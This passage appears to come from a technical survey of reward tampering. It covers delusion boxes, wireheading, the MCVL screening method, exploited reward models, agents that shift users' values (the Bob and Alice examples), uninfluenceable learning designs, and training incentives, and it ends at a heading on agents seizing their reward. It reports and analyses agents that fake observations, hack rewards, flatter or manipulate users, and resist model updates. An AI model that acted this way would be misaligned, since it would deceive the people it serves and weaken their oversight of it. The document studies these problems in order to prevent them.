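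A reinforcement learner can use the box to set its reward to the maximum of 1. Suppose it believes with probability $P$ that the box exists, and that it would earn an average reward of $\bar r$ without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. If the agent does not use it, the most it can expect is $P\bar r + (1-P)$, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay 1 at every step. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

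$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

This threshold is two thirds for an agent that earns 0.5 by honest work and about 91% for one that earns 0.9. Doing well at the real task postpones the problem, but an agent that keeps learning about its world may still become that certain.

Giving the agent a fixed goal does not help if the goal refers to observations. The goal-seeking agent in Ring and Orseau's paper halves the value of success for each step of delay. If the right observations take two steps to fake and five to bring about honestly, the agent will use the box once it believes the box exists with a probability above one eighth. This agent resembles a current-reward agent because it never changes the function that scores its observations, yet in this example it uses the box sooner than the reinforcement learner does. Ring and Orseau add that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes its code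 only after proving the change beneficial, would not be prevented from using the box either.

Using the delusion box also does more damage to the goal-seeking agent than to the reinforcement learner. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its observations, so it can no longer see the world, while the reinforcement learner can overwrite its reward and still see everything else. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a lasting reason not to use the box, because it learns nothing new about the world from observations it has programmed itself.

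### Easy and hard wireheading

Researchers often call an agent's capture of its own reward "wireheading", after experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres and forgot to eat. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. In the easy problem, the agent predicts what its reward system will output and gains by taking control of that system. Scoring plans with the current reward system solves this. In the hard problem, the agent is supposed to satisfy a person but can manipulate any workable measure of her satisfaction. Scoring plans with the current measure does not help if that measure is how pleased she will be.

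Tom Everitt has matched the easy problem to tampering with the reward function itself and the hard problem to tampering with the feedback that trains it. He thinks deceived sensors belong to neither. Demski has suggested splitting the delusion box into easy and hard versions too. The easy version involves an agent whose reward depends on an accurate model of the world, so it knows that the box's images are false and has no use for them. The hard version arises because no agent's model of the world is perfect, so an agent may still mistake some illusions for reality.

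### Rewarding histories and beliefs

Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies for input tampering. One is to compute the reward from the agent's full history of actions and observations instead of from its latest observation. Such a reward function can check whether the agent taped a photograph over the camera before the kitchen appeared clean.

They show that a suitable history-based function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The function can reward the agent for as long as its history matches that policy. In the room with fake diamonds, it would reward the agent only for taking one step up, then stepping right, then stopping. This proves that a solution exists but is no use in practice, since anyone who knew the right policy could program it directly. A useful function would have to recognise success however the agent achieved it, which is hard if the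 agent can change how the observations relate to the facts.

Bill Hibbard proposed the other remedy, which is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs. To predict what it will see next, an agent needs some internal summary of what it has seen. A robot that has taped a photograph over its camera still has to predict what it will see when the tape comes off, so its summary should record that the kitchen is dirty. A reward function that takes this summary as input would not reward the robot for the photograph.

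Observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done. Otherwise, the agent can predict them perfectly without keeping track of the task. In the room with fake diamonds, the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it later, because adding a fifth picture removes all the pictures. Keeping track of the real diamond therefore helps the agent predict what it will see. A robot that could cover its camera permanently would have less need to remember the kitchen. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can gain reward by entering a belief state that the function misreads.

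The way an agent represents its beliefs can also change as it learns. A predictive model might represent 90% confidence that the kitchen is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number would then reward the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent may therefore resist changes to its predictive model, including further training. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to resist them, as long as the reward function is fixed and the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

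Developers also have to train the function that reads the system's beliefs. Demski gives the example of a system that learns to build bridges from labelled data. If the classifier takes camera images as input, the system can fool it by playing a video of a bridge to the camera. Developers can add such videos to the training data as examples of failure, but they cannot anticipate every trick. A classifier that takes the system's model of the physical world as input should do better, because even a convincing video involves no physical bridge.

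But such a classifier could learn the wrong concept. In the training data, people labelled every situation that contains a bridge as containing one. The concept "situations that people labelled as bridges" therefore fits the data at least as well as "bridges" does, and it fits better wherever people made a mistake. More examples of failure cannot separate the two concepts, because nobody can label the same example as both a bridge and not a bridge. Demski suggests asking people to judge imaginary worlds that contain bridges but no one to label them. The system would then have to explain its model of the world in terms that people understand, which is also a difficult problem.

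### Screening what the agent learns from

Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) uses current-reward evaluation with learned reward functions. The agent decides whether to learn from a surprising experience by simulating what it would become if it did. Opryshko and colleagues add this check to standard algorithms that learn from stored experience.

1. The agent acts and records the state, the action, the observed reward and the next state.
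2. If the reward is close to what its reward model predicted, the agent stores the experience and learns from it as usual.
3. Otherwise, it copies its networks twice and trains both copies for the same number of steps. One copy trains on the stored experience alone, the other on the stored experience plus the new one.
4. It simulates how the two resulting policies would behave from the same starting states, and scores both with its current estimator.
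5. It keeps the new experience if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

The estimator adds up predicted rewards for $n$ steps and then uses the agent's value estimate for everything that follows:

$$\hat G_n = R_\psi(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R_\psi(s_1,a_1) + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_\psi(s_{n-1},a_{n-1}) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n).$$

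$R_\psi$ is the learned reward model and $Q_\theta$ is the learned value function. Both stay fixed during a comparison, so the new experience cannot influence its own evaluation. Afterwards, they continue learning from the experience the agent has kept.

The simulated training has to be long enough to change the agent's behaviour. In most of the gridworlds it lasted 5,000 steps or more. Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the policy before and after a single training step, but this did not reliably prevent reward hacking. One step rarely changes the policy, and by the time behaviour did change, the value function and the reward model had both learned to score the hack highly.

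Punishing the agent for suspicious experiences worked less well than discarding them. The punished experiences stayed in memory, so the copies learned to avoid the hack during simulated training. The two copies then behaved alike, and the check no longer identified harmful experiences.

### The 2ε guarantee

Let $J^*(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy under the intended reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ the agent's estimate of it. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than ε for the policies under comparison. Write $\pi_+$ for the policy trained with the new experience and $\pi_0$ for the one trained without it. If the agent keeps the experience, then $\hat J(\pi_+) \geq \hat J(\pi_0)$, and so

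$$J^*(\pi_+) \;\geq\; \hat J(\pi_+) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; \hat J(\pi_0) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; J^*(\pi_0) - 2\varepsilon.$$

An experience that the agent keeps can therefore lower the true value of the forecast policy by at most 2ε. By the same reasoning, the agent never rejects an experience that would raise that value by more than 2ε.

The size of ε depends on the two learned parts. If the agent simulates the world accurately, the reward model is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_R$ in any situation and the value function by at most $\varepsilon_Q$, then

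$$\varepsilon \;\leq\; \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q.$$

With γ = 0.95 and $n$ = 30, the settings for most of the gridworlds, this is about $15.7\,\varepsilon_R + 0.21\,\varepsilon_Q$. If the reward model were accurate to within 0.05 and the value function to within 1, ε would be about 1. The guarantee would then cover hacks that lose more than about 2 points, where a perfect policy could earn at most 20.

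In practice the method may do better than this, because the same estimator scores both policies and many of its errors cancel. But $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in any situation, including those with a hack, and the agent's initial data contain no hacks. The guarantee therefore assumes that a reward model trained only on honest behaviour also scores hacks correctly. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, so a long series of slightly harmful experiences could in principle add up to a loss far greater than 2ε.

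### Seven flawed tasks

Each of the four gridworlds and three robot tasks had its own source of false reward.

| Task | What the agent should do | Source of false reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards by stepping on arrows | A cell that pays 5 points, which the agent can use repeatedly only by moving the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | No penalty for crossing when the supervisor is away, which is half the time |
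| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket that makes every tile look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Deliver diamonds and leave rocks | A switch that changes the reward for a rock from −1 to 10 |
| Reacher | Move the tip of a robot arm to a target | 50 points for holding the tip in one small region for 15 steps |
| Ant | Make a four-legged robot walk forwards | A bonus for striking the ground hard at speed, as if the impact had upset a sensor |
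| HalfCheetah | Make a two-legged robot run | A bonus for running with the front of the body near the ground, where a speed sensor would misread |

MCVL performed about as well as a reference agent trained on the true reward, without rejecting every unexpected reward. In a variant of Box Moving where the agent could collect the 5 points without moving the box down, MCVL kept every experience and learned the best policy. Another version of the method discarded all experiences with unexpected rewards and never reached the best policy, because some of those experiences were useful.

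With the extra simulation, training took 1.8 times as long as with the ordinary algorithm for Reacher, 3.0 times for Ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah, where it rose from 65 minutes to 272. The slowdown depends mainly on how often an unexpected reward triggers a check.

A simpler method did almost as well. The researchers froze the reward model after its initial training and trained the agent on its predictions instead of the observed rewards, with no screening. The resulting agent matched the reference agent in five of the seven tasks. In most of the tasks, then, a reward model trained on clean data was already good enough, and not updating it was sufficient protection.

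The two exceptions were Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering. In Absent Supervisor, nine of the ten runs with a frozen reward model did worse than the worst run of the reference agent, while MCVL performed about as well as the reference agent. In Tomato Watering, the comparison is not fair because MCVL used a special world model that the simpler method could not use. The evidence that screening improves on the simpler method therefore comes mostly from one gridworld. The Ant task provides weak evidence of the same kind. In one run, the agent exploited errors in the frozen reward model until its predicted return was far above anything achievable, while its true performance collapsed.

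### When screening fails

MCVL needs clean initial experience, though it may not need much. In Box Moving, every run avoided the hack after 300 training steps in a safe version of the world. Without that training, MCVL did no better than the ordinary algorithm. An agent that reaches the bonus cell before learning anything about the task has no basis for rejecting the bonus.

Screening also fails if the estimator already scores the hack highly. In the boat-racing game, hitting targets earns points from the start. A reward model trained on ordinary play would learn this and give a high score to a policy of circling the lagoon to hit the same targets. The agent would then have no reason to discard the experiences that led to that policy. MCVL addresses rewards that depart from what the agent has learned to value, but it cannot repair a badly chosen reward.

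Tomato Watering is a small delusion box. An agent at the bucket sees watered tomatoes everywhere, so if it simulates its future observations, it predicts watered tomatoes and scores them highly. MCVL avoided the bucket only when Opryshko and colleagues gave it a world model that tracked each tomato's true condition. The experiment thus supports basing rewards on accurate beliefs, but the researchers supplied those beliefs themselves.

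The experiments simplified the other tasks in a similar way. The agent could usually score the two policies by running them in the environment's own simulator. In Box Moving, replacing the simulator with a small network trained on 50 episodes of random movement worked equally well, but nobody has shown this for the robots. A real robot can't try a hack in the real world first to check how it would score the result.

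Several smaller failures came from poor predictions of the same sort. Increasing the number of supervisors on screen from one to ten changed only what the agent saw, but it made detection less reliable because the networks had never seen such a picture. When the simulated episodes were too short, an agent that stood still and collected false reward scored higher than one that had to cross several poor states to reach a good one. In Rocks and Diamonds, a rock pushed into the goal area could not come out, so two policies compared from that point always looked equally good. The researchers had to compare them from the start of the task.

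### Errors in a frozen reward model

Freezing the reward model would have prevented most of this trouble, because tampering could no longer corrupt it. But a frozen model keeps whatever errors it had when its training stopped, and the agent has the rest of its own training to find them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives a simple example from language models.

In that 2026 paper, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model learned to exploit this and kept apologising until its training collapsed.

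That collapse was easy to notice, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found errors that grew while task performance improved. They trained a robot policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a frozen reward model called Robometer that scores camera images. The policy's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the rate at which it failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When they trained the same policy on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

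The effect also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, the original policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on true completion.

The reward model Robometer would have passed a standard accuracy check, even though it could barely tell successes from wrong-drawer failures. It scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time, but in most failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to score low. When the comparison was with a wrong-drawer failure, Robometer scored the success higher only about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

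Training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace, even if something else scores higher still. The usual form of training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. Under the best policy, the probability of each outcome is its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here $r$ is the score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% achieve nothing, with scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.4, successes rise to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures to about 25%, while attempts that achieve nothing fall to about 45%.

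The robot here exploits an error that was in the reward model from the start, without tampering with the model or the camera. Current-reward evaluation would not prevent this, because the current reward function contains the error.

Luo and colleagues fixed this error without new labels. They redrew the images of each attempt so that every object not mentioned in the instruction was back in its original place, then had Robometer score the redrawn images. The upper drawer now appeared as it had at the start, so opening it further no longer raised the score. Success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. The fix depends on knowing which objects should not count, so it would not catch other kinds of error.

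### Updating the reward model

An alternative is to keep correcting the reward model as the agent finds its mistakes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this on a small language model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the current policy's answers, trained a new reward model on them, and trained the policy against it. A much larger reward model judged the answers in place of humans, so they could measure the true score throughout.

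With one round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance, and the gap between the learned and true scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every method tried. The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from the original model each time. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from the hacks they had learned there, so correcting the reward model does not always correct the agent.

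In this experiment, the policy's outputs could not change the judge. Between rounds, however, a real assistant may influence the people who will supply the next comparisons. Updating the reward model on those comparisons would then correct the errors these people can still recognise, but also add any errors the assistant has led them to make.

One way to avoid that risk is to update the reward model without asking anyone for feedback. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the reward model score several new answers to each prompt and compares each score with the model's predicted average for that prompt. Answers that score clearly above the average become good examples for further training, and those clearly below it become bad ones. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. The method probably makes the model apply what it has already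 learned more consistently, but nothing outside the model corrects its errors. A reward model that overrates apologies would label apologetic answers as good examples and learn to overrate them further.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a different kind of update, in which the reward model also receives the policy's internal activations and adapts as they change. This may help the reward model detect when the policy begins to exploit a pattern. But in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

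MCVL's reward model keeps learning, but only from experiences that pass the check. The check is better at protecting a good reward model than at improving a bad one. Suppose the initial data taught the agent that rocks are valuable, and a user then starts to reward diamonds. Learning from her rewards would produce a policy that delivers fewer rocks. The current reward model would score that policy lower, so the agent would discard the correction as if it were a hack. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated reward model can entrench bad preferences. Developers could let trusted corrections bypass the check, but they would then have to protect that route from the agent and decide whose corrections to trust.

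## Evaluators whose values change

Current-reward evaluation and decoupled approval both let an earlier judgement govern the agent's later behaviour. This protects against later judgements that the agent has corrupted. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and then it is less clear why the earlier judgement should still govern.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to go against either her earlier wishes or her present ones. It may also have helped change her mind. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could learn that soothing her worries works better than urging her to eat well. Alice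 would end up truly content with her diet, though this outcome might have horrified her at the start.

### Values that the agent's actions can change

To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the ordinary MDP to a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are again the states and actions. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes whatever affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state, so an action can change both.

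The corrupt feedback MDP defines corruption as a departure from one true reward function, whereas a DR-MDP has several reward functions and does not mark any of them as true. If no policy is optimal according to all of them, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. Someone then has to choose which reward function scores each step.

A single reward function could treat the person's values as part of the state and take them as an input. Its designer would still have to decide whether to score an action by the person's values before the action, her values after it, or the values she would have had without it.

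### The conspiracy example

Bob does not believe in conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which makes him a sceptic again. His score for each action depends on what he believes at the time.

| | System does nothing | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Convinced Bob | −100 | 100 |

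Each version of Bob also applies his view to times when he would think differently. Sceptical Bob does not want to see the theories even if he comes to believe them, and convinced Bob wants to see them even if he stops believing them.

Suppose the system scores each step by the values Bob holds at that step. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing earns $10H$. Showing him theories every time earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of $100H - 200$. Doing nothing earns more over two steps, 20 to 0, but converting him earns more over three, 100 to 30, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. The system therefore converts Bob whenever its horizon is longer than two steps. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to using this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

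They also prove a more general result for deterministic worlds in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. Suppose that, once changed, she can receive a higher average reward per step than any policy could give her unchanged. Then every optimal policy changes her if the horizon is long enough, because any reward lost in changing her is lost only once, while the gain continues.

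This way of scoring can even lead a system to act against what a person wants both before and after her values change. In another example, she scores inaction 5 and influence 0 before the change, and 25 and 20 after it, so she always prefers inaction. But inaction earns 5 per step, while repeated influence earns 0 once and then 20 per step, so the system influences her. Decoupled approval would handle this case correctly because the change raises both scores by 20, and a constant offset cancels.

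Decoupled approval would not solve Bob's case, because his conversion reverses the order of his scores. If he gave the scores in the table as approval, an agent that could tell what he believed would leave him alone while he was sceptical and keep showing him theories once he was convinced. He prefers inaction by 110 points when sceptical and the theories by 200 when convinced. An agent that pooled his answers would therefore learn to show him the theories if he was convinced more than about 35% of the time.

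One objection is that if Bob truly dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his score for the first exposure should be low enough to outweigh all the later gains. Carroll and colleagues reply that convinced Bob could then raise his own scores to outweigh the dread, and the two Bobs could keep adjusting their scores in response to each other indefinitely. Adding their scores together also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, and nothing in the example justifies that.

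### Lock-in

Scoring every step by Bob's initial values gives a different result. If he starts as a sceptic, the system never shows him the theories, which seems right. If he starts as a believer, it always shows them. If he then begins to doubt for some other reason, the system converts him back, because his original values still score each exposure at 100.

Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting the term "value lock-in", which usually refers to advanced AI fixing the values of a whole society. Retraining the system on Bob's latest views may not help, since by then he may sincerely ask to stay as he is. The same could happen with a population if a widely used system with a fixed reward function kept applying one generation's values to the next. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that alignment methods tend to treat values as stationary, although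 values change through cultural drift, between generations, and when circumstances shift abruptly.

Scoring by initial values does not always preserve those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate being one. The best policy by his initial values is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then scores each step at −10.

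### Values at the start or at each decision

Current-reward evaluation resembles scoring by initial values, but it repeats the calculation at every decision. With a planning horizon of $H$ steps, the two objectives are

$$\text{Start of the interaction: } \sum_{n=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_n, a_n, s_{n+1})$$

$$\text{Decision at time } t\text{: } \sum_{n=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_{t+n}, a_{t+n}, s_{t+n+1})$$

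Carroll and colleagues describe the second objective as essentially identical to that of a TI-ignoring current-reward agent. This equivalence assumes that the agent's reward function is updated as the person's values change. The two agents treat Bob differently only after his values have changed.

| Bob's history | Agent using his values at the start | Agent using his values at each decision |
|---|---|---|
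| Remains a sceptic | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Remains a believer | Shows him theories | Shows him theories |
| Starts as a believer, then comes to doubt | Converts him back | Stops |
| Starts as a sceptic, then a friend converts him | Does nothing, so he becomes a sceptic again | Shows him theories |

Using Bob's values at each decision is better for him if he has recovered, and worse if someone else has misled him. Similarly, an agent that used Alice's values at the start would hold her to her diet, while one that used her values at each decision would order the fast food.

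Whether to undo a change depends on the kind of change, which can't be determined from the scores alone. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise, which energises her. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores them at 100 and −100. Bob's scores are identical, yet many people who would object to converting him would be glad to see Diana nudged, although some would find it paternalistic. A rule based only on the structure of the problem cannot allow Diana's nudge while ruling out Bob's conversion.

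Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that helps a person in a simulated kitchen, where doing a task makes her enjoy it more. At first she cares only about delivering finished dishes. If she handled one onion, she would come to like handling onions as much as delivering dishes, and she would deliver fewer dishes. A robot that judges outcomes by her initial values therefore has a reason to keep her away from the onions.

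A robot that scores outcomes by her current values at each decision at first has the same reason to keep her from getting an onion, if it predicts how her new taste would affect what she does. Claim 3, the guarantee for TI-ignoring agents, does not rule this out, because it applies only when the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions, and people act on their own values. The two robots differ if she gets an onion anyway. The first would keep obstructing her, while the second would take her new preference into account.

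Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose reward model records the views of a user, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns even if he later begins to question them. If it used his current values at each decision, it would support him once he had doubts, but it would have no incentive to prompt them. Either version could help a user who already wanted to recover, because his current values would favour recovery.

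### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which values should count.

| Objective | Values that score the agent's behaviour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at each step | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | Her values at the end | Any change that wins her approval afterwards counts as a success |
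| Initial reward | Her values at the start | Lock-in, and possible misery later |
| Natural shifts | The values she would have had at each step without the agent | The agent can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her values at each step, but the agent may not alter how they develop | Inaction is often the only option |
| Myopic reward | Her present values, for one step only | Quick manipulation still pays, and the agent can't plan |
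| Privileged reward | One set of values chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values she could come to have | Inaction is often the only option |

Final reward is the most permissive towards influence. Even with a single step, it favours converting Bob, which scores 100 by his new values as a believer, over leaving him alone, which scores 10 by his existing values as a sceptic. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to how language models are usually trained on human feedback, where people judge an answer after reading it. The model may then gain by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

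The myopic objective leaves sceptical Bob alone but allows clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon can account for that loss, which was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also reward slower forms of influence. A system may also be less myopic than it looks. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and its developers keep retraining the predictions on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that this procedure amounts to ordinary long-horizon reinforcement learning if the predictions are accurate enough.

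ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is their own proposal. It allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ according to $R_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the agent has to choose one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other passing policy does better on one reward function without doing worse on another. This permits some influence when, for example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the agent may encourage either career. With Bob and Diana,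 the agent has to do nothing, because the sceptic and the tired Diana each rate any influence below inaction. The rule also needs a definition of inaction, which is unclear for a recommender that has to show something.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and use hand-picked scores, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. But the designer in these examples already knows all of the person's possible reward functions and how she moves between them, so better measurement of people's preferences would not remove the problem. The researchers still think acceptable assistants may be possible, since people manage to help one another without a settled theory of whose preferences count.

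Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, agree that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They regard influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and propose limits on it. One limit, reflective endorsement, caps how much a person may object to the whole interaction when she looks back on it with her final values. Once convinced, Bob would not object, so this limit alone has the same weakness as final reward. They combine it with others, including protection against manipulation and a cap on conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments. Those might rule out Bob's conversion, but designers would have to decide what counts as manipulation and where to set the caps. The proposal is a mathematical sketch, so its practical value is unknown.

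### Learning the intended reward function

All of these objectives take the person's reward functions as given. Another approach has the agent treat its reward function as a guess and expect people to correct it. Everitt and colleagues (2021) analyse two such designs, which they call uninfluenceable because the agent's actions cannot change the expected result of its learning.

In **direct learning**, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function $\Theta_*$, which it never observes. It starts with a probability for each candidate function and updates these as it receives data from the user, such as ratings, instructions or corrections. Suppose an agent in the rocks-and-diamonds room thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks. Delivering the diamond earns 1 or −1 per step, and delivering the two rocks earns 2 or −2, so both average 0. If the agent first visits the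 user and learns which she wants, it can expect 1.5 per step. It therefore goes straight to her, whereas a TI-considering agent would avoid her. The agent would gain nothing by flipping the settings itself, because a setting it chose is not evidence of what she wants.

Claim 4 makes this precise under three assumptions: the user's data affect the world only through the agent's actions, the intended reward function reveals nothing about how the world works, and the rewards do not depend on the data. The data can then affect the reward only through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only possible reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function.

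This guarantee is weaker than the one for TI-ignoring agents, because the desire for information can itself cause harm. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. In the example above, the agent loses 1.5 points for each step of delay in learning what she wants. If all its candidate reward functions count only rocks and diamonds, it has no reason to be gentle.

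The agent also needs a correct model of how the user's data relate to what she wants. It cannot learn this model from experience, because it never observes the intended function and so cannot check its guesses, so the designer has to supply it. A common choice assumes that people are approximately rational, picking better options more often than worse ones. If the agent has manipulated the user, her ratings may not fit that assumption, and the agent would then draw the wrong conclusions from them.

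A poor model can also make the agent ignore good corrections. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the user wants rocks, and it believes that her corrections are right only 60% of the time. When she tells it to collect diamonds, the probability that she wants them rises from 1% to about 1.5%, so the agent keeps collecting rocks. It would switch to diamonds only after twelve such corrections, if it treated each as independent evidence, whereas a TI-ignoring agent would switch after the first.

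The second design, the **counterfactual reward function**, does not require this model to be specified. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed safe policy, and optimises that function in the real world. In the rocks-and-diamonds room, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that she would then have corrected its reward function to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds whatever the actual settings are. According to Claim 5, under the three assumptions made for TI-considering agents, the agent's only possible reason to influence the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. The agent can learn to predict the counterfactual function from experience if users respond to events in the same stable way under both policies. But it may ignore a real correction that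 the user would not have made under the safe policy, such as one prompted by something she learned from the agent's work.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining either design with TI-ignoring planning, so that the agent learns what the user wants but has no reason to stop her from replacing the learning process. If it began to ignore her, she could switch it to the last reward function she gave it.

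Both designs assume a single fixed task, so they do not settle which of a changing person's values should count. A direct learner that receives feedback from Bob both before and after he is convinced would treat it as conflicting evidence about one reward function. If it treated each piece of feedback as equally reliable, the result would depend partly on how much Bob gave at each stage. The designer could have it discount convinced Bob's feedback, but that would mean choosing in advance which values to privilege. Letting the intended function change along with Bob would bring back the original problem, because the agent's actions could then affect its reward by changing his future values. Being able to replace the learning process does not settle the question either, because after a conversion convinced Bob decides whether to replace it.

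## Training incentives and the aims of the trained model

Even if designers agreed on whose values should count, they would still need a model that acts on those values. They choose how to train a neural network and then have to find out what it has learned. The claim that a design gives an agent no incentive to tamper can therefore mean three things, and the proofs support some better than others.

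| Claim | Decoupled approval | Current-reward evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering does not raise the quantity the design optimises | Tabular DA-QL converges to the policy with the highest true approval, if corruption is additive and query-independent | Follows from the influence diagrams, if their assumptions hold |
| Training does not push the model towards tampering | Corruption cancels from the average DA-PG update, but the proof of steady improvement covers only mixtures of two fixed policies | MCVL limits the harm from each experience the agent keeps, if its estimates are accurate |
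| The trained model does not try to tamper | Not proved | Not proved |

An algorithm can receive feedback that favours good behaviour and still learn to tamper, as DA-QL did without its importance-sampling correction. A model might also tamper even if no update ever favoured it. Uesato and colleagues set this possibility aside when they define convergence incentives, and leave open whether an agent could still tamper after training in which good checks prevented tampering. They suggest studying this first with linear function approximation, in which the agent estimates values as weighted sums of features, so what it learns about one state carries over to others.

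### How training in one situation affects another

Under Uesato's definition, an update incentive is aligned if an update made in a state improves the agent's behaviour in that same state. A tabular learner stores separate estimates for each state, so an update in one doesn't affect the others, but a neural network uses the same weights for every state, so an update in one can change its behaviour in others.

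Suppose an assistant has one parameter that sets how often it edits a settings file, whatever the file controls. In nine steps out of ten, the file controls the printer, and the evaluator scores editing it 1 point higher than leaving it alone. In the remaining step, the file controls the user's feedback form, and the evaluator scores editing it 5 points lower. Decoupling removes the effect of any additive corruption, so the average update to the parameter is proportional to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, which favours editing. The assistant therefore learns to edit both files, even though the average update from each state improved its behaviour in that state, as the definition requires.

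A larger network could learn to tell the files apart if its training included enough feedback forms. If the training included none, the result would depend on which files the network happened to treat as similar.

A planner that applies a written reward function to predicted states avoids part of this problem, because it chooses actions using the function its designers gave it. But a network trained on scores from that function may learn to pursue something that only coincided with high scores in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. A model could similarly learn to pursue whatever produces high scores, including tampering.

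### The case that advanced agents would seize their reward

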